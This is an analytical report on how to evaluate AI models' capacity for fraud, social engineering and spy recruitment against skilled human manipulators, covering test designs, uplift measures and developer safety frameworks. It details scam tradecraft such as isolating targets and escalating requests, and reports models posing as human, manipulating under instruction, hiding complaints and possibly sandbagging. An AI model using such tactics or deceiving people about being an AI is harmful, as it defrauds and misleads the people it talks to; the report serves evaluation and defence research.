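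In their voice phishing study, Heiding and colleagues calculated that using human callers at American wages would lose money, while several AI systems could make a profit. A syndicate that holds workers captive has very different labour costs, so automation may appeal sooner to small groups of fraudsters who would otherwise have to pay someone to make the calls.

By September 2026 criminals could buy at least one product that went further than anything the insiders had described. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) reports on research by the security firm Group-IB into Balonx, a phishing kit with a module in which a language model poses as a bank employee and conducts the entire phone conversation. KnowBe4, which sells security training, gives no success rate, so it is unclear whether the model is as effective as a human caller.

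This kind of use is hard to detect when the conversation looks friendly. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 synthetic conversations from the early stages of a romance-baiting scam. The tools flagged some messages, but every flag was a mistake, such as treating a harmless joke as harassment. One of the same tools caught almost 98% of simulated tax scams, where the threats are explicit. A developer who counted only the frauds that such tools detect would miss almost all scams that rely on false friendship.

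The spread of AI also makes it harder to measure what fraudsters can do without it. The FBI and FTC figures for 2025 don't separate losses to unaided fraudsters from losses to those who used a model to translate or draft their messages. Evaluators who want a purely human baseline for romance fraud may have to use records from before about 2024.

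## Skills of human professionals that AI evaluations leave out

Con artists and recruiters use several skills to win over one person, but an AI evaluation usually tests one or two of them. The table divides the work into twelve skills. "Yes" means that researchers have measured how well an AI system performs the skill on real people or real material. "Partly" means that a test included the skill, but only briefly, at low stakes or without scoring it separately.

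| Skill | Human evidence that it matters | Tested? | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | The Odido caller passed for a colleague by using internal terms | Yes | Automatic profiles of email recipients (Heiding and colleagues) |
| Choosing whom to approach and whom to drop | Scam compounds drop people who doubt or rarely reply | No | None; researchers assign the targets |
| Sustaining a false identity | Compound workers keep up a persona for months | Partly | The one-week texting trial (Gressel and colleagues) |
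| Picking the moment | Wartime recruiters learned to test reactions before asking openly | No | None; researchers decide when the request comes |
| Building trust over weeks | Romance-baiting scammers and recruiters both spend months on it | Partly | Four weeks of daily chats (Kirk and colleagues) |
| Moving from small requests to large ones | Interrogators in the Korean War began with mild criticisms | No | A petition, then a donation (Akbulut and colleagues) |
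| Answering suspicion | Some DEF CON callers froze when asked for a staff number | Partly | AI calls to volunteers with warnings (Figueiredo and colleagues) |
| Cutting the target off from advice | Scammers move victims to private messaging apps | No | None |
| Combining phone, text and face-to-face contact | Scammers support their texts with short video calls | No | Separate tests of emails and calls |
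| Working as a team | Compound workers hand valuable victims to senior staff | Partly | AI emails with human corrections (Heiding and colleagues) |
| Securing the final costly act | Compound managers trust only their best people with it | Partly | Donations of up to £1 (Hackenburg and colleagues) |
| Keeping the person committed afterwards | Aldrich Ames spied for nine years after planning a single sale | No | Follow-up surveys months later (Hackenburg and colleagues) |

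Most of the evidence on human professionals comes from insiders' accounts and single cases. It shows what professionals take the trouble to do, but not how much each skill adds to their success. The Twente experiments found that claiming authority made no difference, although it had looked like an essential skill, so some untested skills may also matter less than professionals think.

### Skills that other tests already cover

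Persuasion tests arguably don't need to cover every skill on this list, because researchers measure some of them elsewhere. This is largely true of researching the target. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes an AI agent that identified the people behind pseudonymous accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, which would take a human investigator hours. In related tests that matched accounts belonging to the same person, the AI methods found up to 68% of the true matches, with 90% of their proposed matches correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), reports that a group of AI agents collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%.

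AI systems can also use what they find out about people to personalise messages. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), emails that models wrote from people's social media posts scored between 75% and 92% for personalisation, while real spear phishing emails scored 8.6%. However, language models did the scoring, and the scores didn't depend on whether the emails deceived anyone.

An attacker has to find facts about a target and also judge which ones will matter to that person. The small models in the German university study did worst with the employees who had the most information online. The things a recruiter most wants to know, such as whether an official feels passed over, may not be online, but people may tell a friendly model about them. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long study, participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average. In the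 first week, people who talked to the model about emotional topics were 4 points more comfortable than those who discussed politics. In the fourth week, the difference was 9 points.

Other tests cover parts of sustaining a false identity. Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) could not reliably tell AI-generated scam calls from human recordings. They often mistook AI voices with hesitations and breathing for human ones, and monotone human voices for AI. Gressel and colleagues told models from three companies to pose as human, and no model identified itself as an AI when asked questions such as "Are you a bot?" in 300 separate sessions. During the week of texting, their system once forgot a volunteer's name, and the volunteer accepted a simple excuse about being forgetful. But the volunteers could not check whether the stranger texting them existed, whereas an employee can look up a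 supposed colleague in the staff directory.

A model's score for one skill may not predict its score for another, which makes it hard for a developer to combine such results into one argument about the model. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.25 among the eight tests that gave stable results. It was 0.03 among the three that involved manipulation, including a game in which the model plays a con artist asking for money. Some of the disagreement arose because models refused certain tasks. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model with a low score in the con artist game would also be bad at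 a skill such as keeping up a pretext.

### Why researchers leave skills out

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) calls for tests that include adaptive targeting, lasting relationships and faked approval from other people. It suggests running them on consenting participants or synthetic personas, but both options have serious drawbacks.

Ethics rules forbid researchers from causing participants real losses, and the other protections participants need also remove parts of the fraud. An ethics board allowed Gressel and colleagues to deceive their volunteers partly because the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging. To keep the risks that low, the researchers ended the trial after a week and banned links, which a scammer might use to direct a victim to a fake investment platform. Software checked for signs of distress, and a researcher read the messages twice a day.

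Consent changes how participants behave, and the direction of the change depends on what researchers tell them. Participants in Francia et al. knew that the emails were fake, so they were probably on guard. Heiding et al. and Gressel et al. avoided this by using cover stories, but these may have made people more cooperative than usual. Researchers can't correct for either effect without knowing its size.

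Participants also stay in conversations that other people would leave, because studies require a minimum amount of contact. If a model persuades 40% of people who have to stay, but only one stranger in ten would keep replying, its success rate among strangers is 4%. The studies can't measure how many strangers would keep replying, because their design keeps nearly everyone in the conversation.

Resource demands and secrecy add to the problem. Gausen ranks five ways to evaluate influence by the resources they need. From least to most demanding, they are automated tests of whether a model refuses, conversations with simulated users, expert red-teaming, monitoring of real use, and randomised trials with people. The first two are the most common. Gressel and colleagues withheld their system's code, its instructions and the scam playbook because criminals could use them. This was sensible, but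 other teams can't easily repeat the trial with a newer model as a result.

### Targets played by language models

Researchers can repeatedly test financial scams on simulated targets without harming anyone. The results are useful only if the targets respond to influence roughly as people would, and there is growing evidence that ordinary language models don't.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5, which made real arguments, with a deliberately bad persuader that wrote the same sentence every turn, saying that the proposition under discussion was true (or false). Language models played the targets, and on average the repeated sentence moved them further than GPT-5 did. In one example, about government censorship of the internet, GPT-5 moved the simulated target by less than one point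 out of 100, and the repeated sentence moved it by 89.

Moore and colleagues then built a target whose beliefs are stored in a Bayesian network, a set of linked statements that each have a probability. If the target believes that short videos reduce attention span, for example, it is more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. A language model splits each incoming message into claims, and the system adjusts the linked beliefs according to how relevant each claim is and how well its style suits the target. A language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

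The choice of target changed which persuader looked best. Moore and colleagues ranked the program that repeated one sentence alongside five leading models. The program came second of six when the target was a plain language model, first when the target was a language model whose instructions described the linked beliefs, and last when the target was Bayesian. A developer who relied on either of the first two targets could have concluded that the program was more persuasive than most leading models.

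The Bayesian target is a limited improvement. A language model rated its behaviour about as human-like as that of real people (81 and 80 out of 100), and rated a plain model's at 65. But when Moore and colleagues used the simulators to predict real people's beliefs on one topic, the Bayesian target's average error was 0.143, hardly better than the plain model's 0.145. The Bayesian target also leaves out trust between two people and threats to someone's identity, which a romance scammer relies on far more than on arguments about social media.

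Other studies also suggest that simulated targets are imperfect substitutes for real people. In Shen and colleagues' study, models underestimated how much people's beliefs would change. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones, so a simulated target can distort the persuader's behaviour as well as the outcome. Dementaviciute and colleagues got fairly similar rankings of persuaders when they changed which model played the target. But in a test about eating less meat, the ranking against an easily persuaded character had no clear relation to the ranking against a stubborn one. Tests on easily persuaded characters may therefore not show which persuaders would succeed with designated targets, who may well be stubborn.

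Simulated targets can show what a model will try, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it would succeed.

### Choosing a target, or having no choice

Researchers assign each participant to a persuader, so nobody has measured whether an AI system can tell promising targets from hopeless ones. They could measure this by letting the system decide whom to drop, then making it continue with some of those people to see whether they were harder to persuade.

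Suppose a system exchanges messages with 100 volunteers, keeps 40 and drops 60. Of the 40 it keeps, 20 (50%) agree to a harmless request. The researchers then pick 30 of the 60 dropped volunteers at random and have the system continue with them, and three (10%) agree. At that rate, about six of all 60 would have agreed, so if the system had kept everyone, its success rate would have been about 26%. The gap between 10% and 50% shows how well the system chooses its targets. The 10% also estimates how often persistence works on people who would otherwise have been dropped, which scam compounds never reveal. However, volunteers would have to be free to leave at any time, and those who left would probably be the hardest to persuade.

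Measuring success against designated targets requires a different test, which security firms could run with their clients' permission. Each client would name one employee before the tester began any research, and the tester could not switch to anyone else. The success rate would count every named employee, including those who never answered the phone. If testers succeeded with 10 of 50, the true rate would probably lie between 11% and 33%. Randomly assigning the employees to professional testers or an AI system would provide the direct comparison that is missing. With about 80 employees in each group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 40%.

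Firms already know how to run tests like this, and the employees wouldn't suspect they were being tested. But clients would rule out threats, approaches to an employee's family and months of false friendship. Organisations that volunteer may also have better defences than those that don't.

### Trust that leads to a request

Kirk and colleagues' model made no requests, and Gressel and colleagues' system made its request only at the end of a week of trust-building. No volunteers received the request on the first day, so we can't tell how much that week contributed to the result.

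A trial could combine the two designs by having the same AI system make the same small request after a randomly chosen delay of one day, one week or four weeks. If 20% of people agreed after a day and 30% after four weeks, detecting the difference would take about 290 people per group. Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people for each version of their model, and 89% of participants completed the month, so a trial of this size is practical. A second set of groups with human partners would provide a baseline.

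The result would apply to friendships that people enter by joining a study. It would not show whether a text from a stranger could start a friendship, or what happens in the fifth month of one. An ethics board might also reasonably object to a stronger version of the study, because participants who trusted the system more would be more hurt when they learned the truth.

### Small requests and timing

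A con artist may ask for something trivial long before asking for money. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiment, participants could similarly sign a petition and then donate, but both requests appeared in a questionnaire after the conversation with the model had ended. The results therefore can't show whether a model could use a small favour to get a larger one. They also can't show whether signing made people more likely to donate, because everyone went through the same steps.

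To test whether a model gains from building up to a large favour, researchers could have it ask one group for the favour immediately and work up to it with another. They could also test timing by letting the model choose when to ask in some conversations and fixing a random moment in others. Moore and colleagues' data suggest that timing could matter. People rated their belief after every message from GPT-5, and about half barely moved. The rest moved a long way early and then drifted partly back, so a persuader who waited until the end would have missed the best moment to ask.

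Asking for a rating after every message can change how people respond, so a timing experiment should record only whether they agree to the request. The experiment would also probably last hours or weeks at most, while a recruiter may wait a year for an official to miss a promotion.

### Suspicion and outside advice

Most tests report one overall success rate, which doesn't show whether the persuader can overcome doubt. A caller who succeeds with 40% of people might be succeeding only with those who never question him. Authorised telephone tests could record which employees raised doubts and how many of them complied anyway. Employees who don't know about the test have real doubts, unlike volunteers playing a secretary. An AI caller and a professional would have to call separate departments, since an employee who warned colleagues could spoil both results.

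Advice from other people is harder to test. Akbulut and colleagues forbade participants to leave the browser window so that they couldn't discover that the charities were invented. A scammer would have to isolate the target himself, but the researchers did this for the model. In the finance and health experiments, they also counted a wish to talk to a professional adviser as a sign of commitment, although a fraudster is likely to lose a victim who wants to call a financial adviser.

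A better experiment would offer a randomly chosen half of the participants an independent adviser. If a model persuaded 60% of people without an adviser and 30% of those offered one, the offer would have halved its success rate. Transcripts would show whether the model discouraged people from asking for advice. Researchers could not let it turn participants against their relatives, so they would not learn how well a model can isolate someone over months, but they could use simulated targets to see whether it tries.

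### Several channels and several people

Moore and colleagues also had GPT-5 speak to 24 people, and it changed their opinions more than a neutral conversation did. Participants could read a transcript as they talked, so even this test did not fully reproduce a telephone call. Tests of phishing emails and scam calls also exist, but professionals combine channels, and an email that would fail on its own may make the next day's call believable.

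An authorised test could send some employees an email, call others and do both with a third group. Suppose the email alone works on 5% and the call alone on 20%. If the two worked independently, doing both would work on 1 − (0.95 × 0.80), or 24%, of the third group. A much higher rate would mean that each makes the other more convincing.

An AI system can't visit an office, but it can advise someone who does. Researchers could repeat the Twente experiment, in which strangers asked for office keys, and give half of the visitors advice from a model beforehand. This would test a version of Mulligan's proposal for an AI that advises an officer in real time, though handing over a key is a much smaller step than agreeing to spy.

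The same approach would work for teams of models and people. Gressel and colleagues expect criminals to automate the friendly conversations first and leave the final request to skilled people, so testing a model alone may miss the most likely arrangement. In a trial, the model could build trust with every participant, then make the request itself in half of the cases and hand over to a trained person in the other half. The trial would show whether trust survives the handover. It would be weaker evidence of what a senior scammer could do, unless the trained person had comparable experience.

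### The costly act and what follows

Nobody will approve an experiment that takes people's savings, but an authorised test can involve a large sum without anyone losing it. An AI caller could ask an employee to redirect a supplier's payment to an account that her employer secretly controls. The employee would believe the payment was real and might fear for her job if it went wrong. This test would be far closer to a real fraud than an experiment in which people give away part of a £1 bonus. But she would be risking her employer's money, and people may guard their own more carefully.

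To study requests for personal money, researchers could give participants £1, £10 or £50 and measure how quickly compliance falls as the amount rises. But even £50 received that morning is unlike a pension, and results from those three amounts could not safely be extrapolated to £50,000.

Fraudsters who want a second payment and intelligence officers running agents stay in touch with their targets. Follow-up surveys, such as those by Hackenburg and colleagues, measure how much of an effect remains after months without contact. A trial could instead take people who had agreed to an ongoing commitment, such as a small weekly task, and have the model keep contacting a randomly chosen half of them. It would regularly offer everyone an easy way to quit. The difference in quitting rates between the two halves would measure the model's skill at keeping people committed. Real agents rarely have an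 easy way out, because confessing after handing over a secret could mean prison.

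## Whether test scores can show that a model falls short of a skilled human manipulator

Even a developer who had run all of these tests would still have to get from the scores to a claim about safety. An inability argument that compares a model with people has four premises:

1. The test measures the ability that the threat requires.
2. The model performed close to its best.
3. The human group represents skilled practitioners.
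4. A model that scores below that group poses an acceptable risk.

Test scores can't show that models fall short of skilled humans at changing opinions by text, since AI systems already beat debaters and canvassers at that. The case looks stronger for phishing. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment at a German university, 10% of employees clicked on the AI's personalised emails and 24% on a human expert's. One could conclude that the models tested were too weak to be dangerous.

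### Whether one test predicts another

Getting someone to click a link falls short of stealing their password or emptying their account, so the German result is useful only if skill at one task predicts skill at others. Recent evidence on this is discouraging.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In one, the model was a seller answering questions about a product that might have known defects. In others it bargained over tokens, argued the false side of a debate in front of three AI jurors, or sorted a manager's email when it had a reason to hide complaints. For each of the first five settings they built, Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much they manipulated when their instructions allowed it. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting barely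 predicted its rank in another. The model that manipulated most in the debates manipulated least as a seller. Dementaviciute and colleagues found a similar figure, 0.03, for three other manipulation tests.

Six models are too few to show much about any one pair of settings. The strongest negative correlation was −0.60, and two unrelated rankings of six models would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time. The average over ten pairs is more reliable. But most of the scores measure how willing a model was to manipulate rather than how skilled it was, and the targets were other models or scripts.

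A developer could reply that different kinds of influence share components. Zaman and colleagues found some regularity. When manipulation meant misrepresenting facts, models responded most to how useful it was for the task. When it meant taking an action or misstating their intentions, models responded more to their instructions or to penalties. The researchers correctly predicted that the email task would belong with the actions. This helps explain what leads models to manipulate, but not which models would succeed.

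Rankings also matter less to an inability argument than they seem to, because a developer needs to know whether its model is below a dangerous level, not whether it ranks third or fifth. If every model were very bad at every task, the rankings would be random and all the models would be safe.

The reply is most convincing when the threat requires the skill that the model lacks. A model that couldn't hold a live conversation couldn't carry out voice phishing by itself, however good its emails were. But models can already speak convincingly and keep up a false identity for a week, so the most obvious gaps of this kind have closed. A mediocre average across several tasks is much weaker evidence that a model falls short, because the model could still be strong at the one task that matters.

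Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers rely on a proxy task only after showing that it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation in scores. That corresponds to a correlation above 0.5, far higher than either average for manipulation.

### Whether the model did its best

A model can score badly because it lacks an ability, refuses to use it, or is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). In Zaman and colleagues' email task, Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost no complaints, even with explicit permission. GPT-5.5 hid slightly more under a mildly selfish instruction than when it had permission. An evaluator who tried only the permissive instruction would have missed this increase.

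Telling a model that its performance counts may not help either. In four of the six settings, the incentive was only stated in the instructions, and on average it hardly changed how much the models manipulated. Incentives built into the task's rules had a much larger effect.

Criminals may also work harder than evaluators to get the most out of a model. Google acknowledges in its safety framework that other actors may put significantly more effort into this than it puts into assessing risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats one-time capability tests as a lower bound on what a model could do in the real world, but showing that a model falls short of a skilled human manipulator requires an upper bound.

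Developers can reduce this problem by testing versions of a model that don't refuse, giving them suitable tools and training them on successful conversations. They can also require the model to score well below the human group, though how far below is a matter of judgement. AISI's extra training made a small model as persuasive as much larger ones, so a margin of a point or two would offer little protection.

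### Whether debaters and canvassers resemble criminals

We can't infer from debaters' or canvassers' test scores how well they would do as fraudsters or case officers. Debaters argue openly about a subject, whereas a fraudster can choose the target and lie about everything, and a case officer can offer money, a visa and years of attention. Canvassers are closer to fraudsters because they ask strangers for money, but they ask for sums people can afford, on behalf of a real charity.

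Evaluators can sometimes show that a model falls short of professional manipulators without recruiting any. If the model does worse than students reading from a script, and professionals do better than the students at the same task, then the model also does worse than the professionals.

A model's loss to strong human manipulators is less reassuring than a loss to weak ones, because many criminals aren't experts. The German models lost to an expert, but a model could fall well short of a skilled manipulator and still match the scam compounds' recruits or ShinyHunters' scripted callers, who already do serious harm. For fraud, the relevant human standard is therefore closer to the least able person who can commit it profitably.

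The standard for recruiting an official is probably much higher, but intelligence services don't publish the scores that evaluators would need to set it.

Evaluators could get a baseline closer to real practitioners by hiring authorised social engineers, who do similar work legally. Retired case officers could play their old role in an exercise. Former scam workers have the most relevant experience of romance-baiting, but many are trafficking survivors, and asking them to deceive people again would be hard to justify.

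Whichever group evaluators choose, they need enough attempts to show that the model is worse. Suppose professional testers succeed with 10 of 50 employees and a model succeeds with 6 of 50. The model's true success rate could be anywhere from 22 percentage points lower than the testers' to 6 points higher. With 500 employees in each group and the same success rates, it would be about 3 to 13 points lower. A report of "no significant difference" may therefore only mean that the study was too small. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how large a difference would matter and testing whether the result falls inside that limit.

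### When a lower success rate does more harm

Suppose a con artist succeeds with 10% of targets and a model with only 2%. The con artist has time for 20 people and deceives two of them. The model talks to 10,000 and deceives 200. It would deceive as many people as the con artist even if it succeeded with one person in 5,000.

The German experiment shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The AI's emails got 330 clicks and the expert's got 24, because the AI wrote to 33 times as many people.

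But fraudsters need more than time. If a gang has only enough accomplices to move 30 stolen payments before the banks reverse them, it gains nothing from the model's other 170 successes. Ten thousand conversations are also easier to notice than 20. These limits shrink the model's advantage, but with 30 payments the model would still take money from 15 times as many people as the con artist.

The model's advantage from talking to many people disappears when the target is one particular person. If only one administrator has the password, the con artist has a 10% chance of getting it and the model has a 2% chance, even if the model also talks to 9,999 other people.

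Many cases fall somewhere between one possible target and thousands. The table shows the chance of at least one success, assuming attempts are independent, nobody raises the alarm and the con artist still has time for only 20 people.

| People who have what the attacker wants | Con artist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 105 | 88% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 88% | over 99.9% |

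The model needs about 105 possible targets to match a skilled human manipulator. A large company has more than 105 employees with a login, but probably far fewer who can reach its most sensitive systems.

Approaching the administrator again under another identity would help only if she had objected to the first story rather than to the request itself. Each attempt would also give her another reason to be suspicious.

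A low success rate is therefore better evidence of safety when the threat depends on manipulating one particular person. Even then, developers have to consider what that person controls, because a 2% chance of stealing someone's savings is a much smaller risk than a 2% chance of stealing the weights of a leading AI model.

### From winning debates to recruiting officials

It is just as doubtful that high test scores show a model can match a skilled manipulator. AI systems have beaten elite debaters at changing opinions, but this doesn't show that they could persuade an official to spy. The participants in those debates had agreed to talk and risked nothing, whereas an official would have to answer a stranger, commit a serious crime and perhaps go on committing it for years.

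If manipulation results don't carry over between tasks, a model's score on one task, high or low, is poor evidence of whether it is dangerous on another. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Their argument is a good reason to test a persuasive model more thoroughly, but it isn't evidence that the model could recruit anyone.

### Which human limits also apply to AI

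A sceptic could argue that the main limits on human professionals come from their targets and circumstances, and that AI would face the same ones. An official who fears prison has as much reason to refuse an AI as a human recruiter. A bank can block a transfer whether a person or an AI talked the customer into it. According to former CIA officers, the agency's most valuable Soviet agents volunteered, which suggests that even very skilled recruiters had limited influence over people who weren't already willing.

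Some experiments also suggest that extra skill brings only modest gains. Individual debaters differed little in persuasiveness, and the AI lost its lead over them when it had to write at human speed. In Zaman and colleagues' debates, the jurors' starting opinions had about four times as much effect as the persuader's incentives, and the persuader's instructions mattered even less. The jurors were language models, so this result is weak evidence about people.

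The opposing argument is that AI systems can be more patient than any one person, do more work in parallel and draw on more knowledge. A case officer eventually moves to another post, but a model could message an official occasionally for years and still be in contact when she misses a promotion. It could also talk to dozens of her colleagues at once to find out what she wants, and discuss her specialism with her in her own language.

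These advantages give the persuader more time and knowledge, but they do much less to overcome a target's fear of prison or satisfy her wish to meet the person who promises to protect her. AI is therefore likely to make a bigger difference to fraud than to the recruitment of officials. In fraud, cheaper conversations would let scam compounds pursue people they now drop.

Patience could also backfire. A relationship that lasts for years gives the target more chances to check the story and a security service more chances to discover the relationship. Experiments that last a week or a month can't show which effect would be stronger.

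### Measuring uplift instead

A model that can't replace a skilled manipulator can still be useful to criminals if it makes an ordinary one better. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam networks that used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and less obviously foreign. One romance-baiting network often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, replying to their social media posts about golf.

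Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to measure this help directly, as uplift. They define it as the ratio

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

The people without the model can still use ordinary tools such as search engines. Testing the model alone as a third group shows whether the people using it add anything or merely pass on its output.

Heiding and colleagues' spear phishing experiment gives a rough example. AI-written emails that people corrected had a click rate of 56%, against 54% for emails by human experts, so U is about 1.04, which is almost no uplift per email. This measure leaves out the time that AI saves. If AI let one person send 20 times as many personalised emails in an hour, clicks per hour would rise about 21-fold while uplift per email stayed at 1.04. Evaluators studying mass fraud should measure results per hour or per pound,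 while those worried about a specific target should measure the chance of success with that person.

The ratio can also mislead when baseline success rates differ. Increases from 0.1% to 0.5% and from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, but the first adds four victims per thousand people and the second adds 400. Vaccaro and colleagues mention U ≥ 5 as an example of an effect large enough to matter for safety. At the University of Twente, student callers without AI persuaded 40% of unwarned employees to install software. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, a model could never give those callers an uplift above 2.5.

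If people without the model never succeed, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a sign that the model gives people an ability they didn't have before. But in a small study, people without the model may fail every time by chance. If their true success rate were 5%, they would fail 20 attempts in a row more than a third of the time.

An uplift study still needs a human baseline, which is the group working without the model. It also leaves doubt about whether a safe task can stand in for a crime and whether the participants resemble criminals. But it fits the way scam compounds already use AI. A study of professional testers, some with a model and some without, would both measure uplift and fill the gap in human baselines.

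### What developers' safety frameworks compare models with

Google's framework defines its manipulation threshold partly by the "additional expected harm" a model would cause, which a footnote explains is relative to a world without generative AI. The definition doesn't mention a human persuader. Google does use a human comparison for AI research, where one threshold is the ability to automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

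Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the company's manipulation threshold to results from an earlier, smaller version of Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, with 610 people. The chatbot did better than the cards on most measures, but the results were not close to the level that would trigger an alert, so Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. The model reached none of the company's other thresholds either, and the company judged it acceptable to release. This is an inability argument, but it does not compare the model with human persuaders. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a chapter on manipulation, with sections on threat models and on drawing out the model's abilities.

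OpenAI has changed its position more than once on whether manipulation belongs in its frameworks. In April 2025, it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi was unconvinced, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the dangers of persuasion would not stay mundane and reversible. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the decision seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

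OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also covers manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no capability levels for it, though it does for the other risks. The levels for loss of control compare the model with expert humans. OpenAI is rewriting its older Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

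Vaccaro and colleagues point out that Anthropic committed to measuring uplift when it pledged to find out whether its models would "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That pledge concerns weapons, however, so it doesn't supply a human comparison for manipulation.

OpenAI thinks that monitoring after a model's release may work better against manipulation than testing before it. This is reasonable for its examples, such as influence operations and election interference, because a campaign aimed at millions of people leaves many traces. Monitoring would be less effective against a patient attempt to befriend one administrator, since the moderation tools that Gressel and colleagues tried could not detect a false friendship.

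Google DeepMind's work on hacking suggests a way to build human performance into a manipulation threshold. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, divided each into phases and asked experts what each phase had cost. It then estimated how much of the work AI could take over. Researchers could do the same for the Odido intrusion, a romance-baiting scam and a recruited spy, counting the hours people spent on research, conversation and keeping the target's trust.
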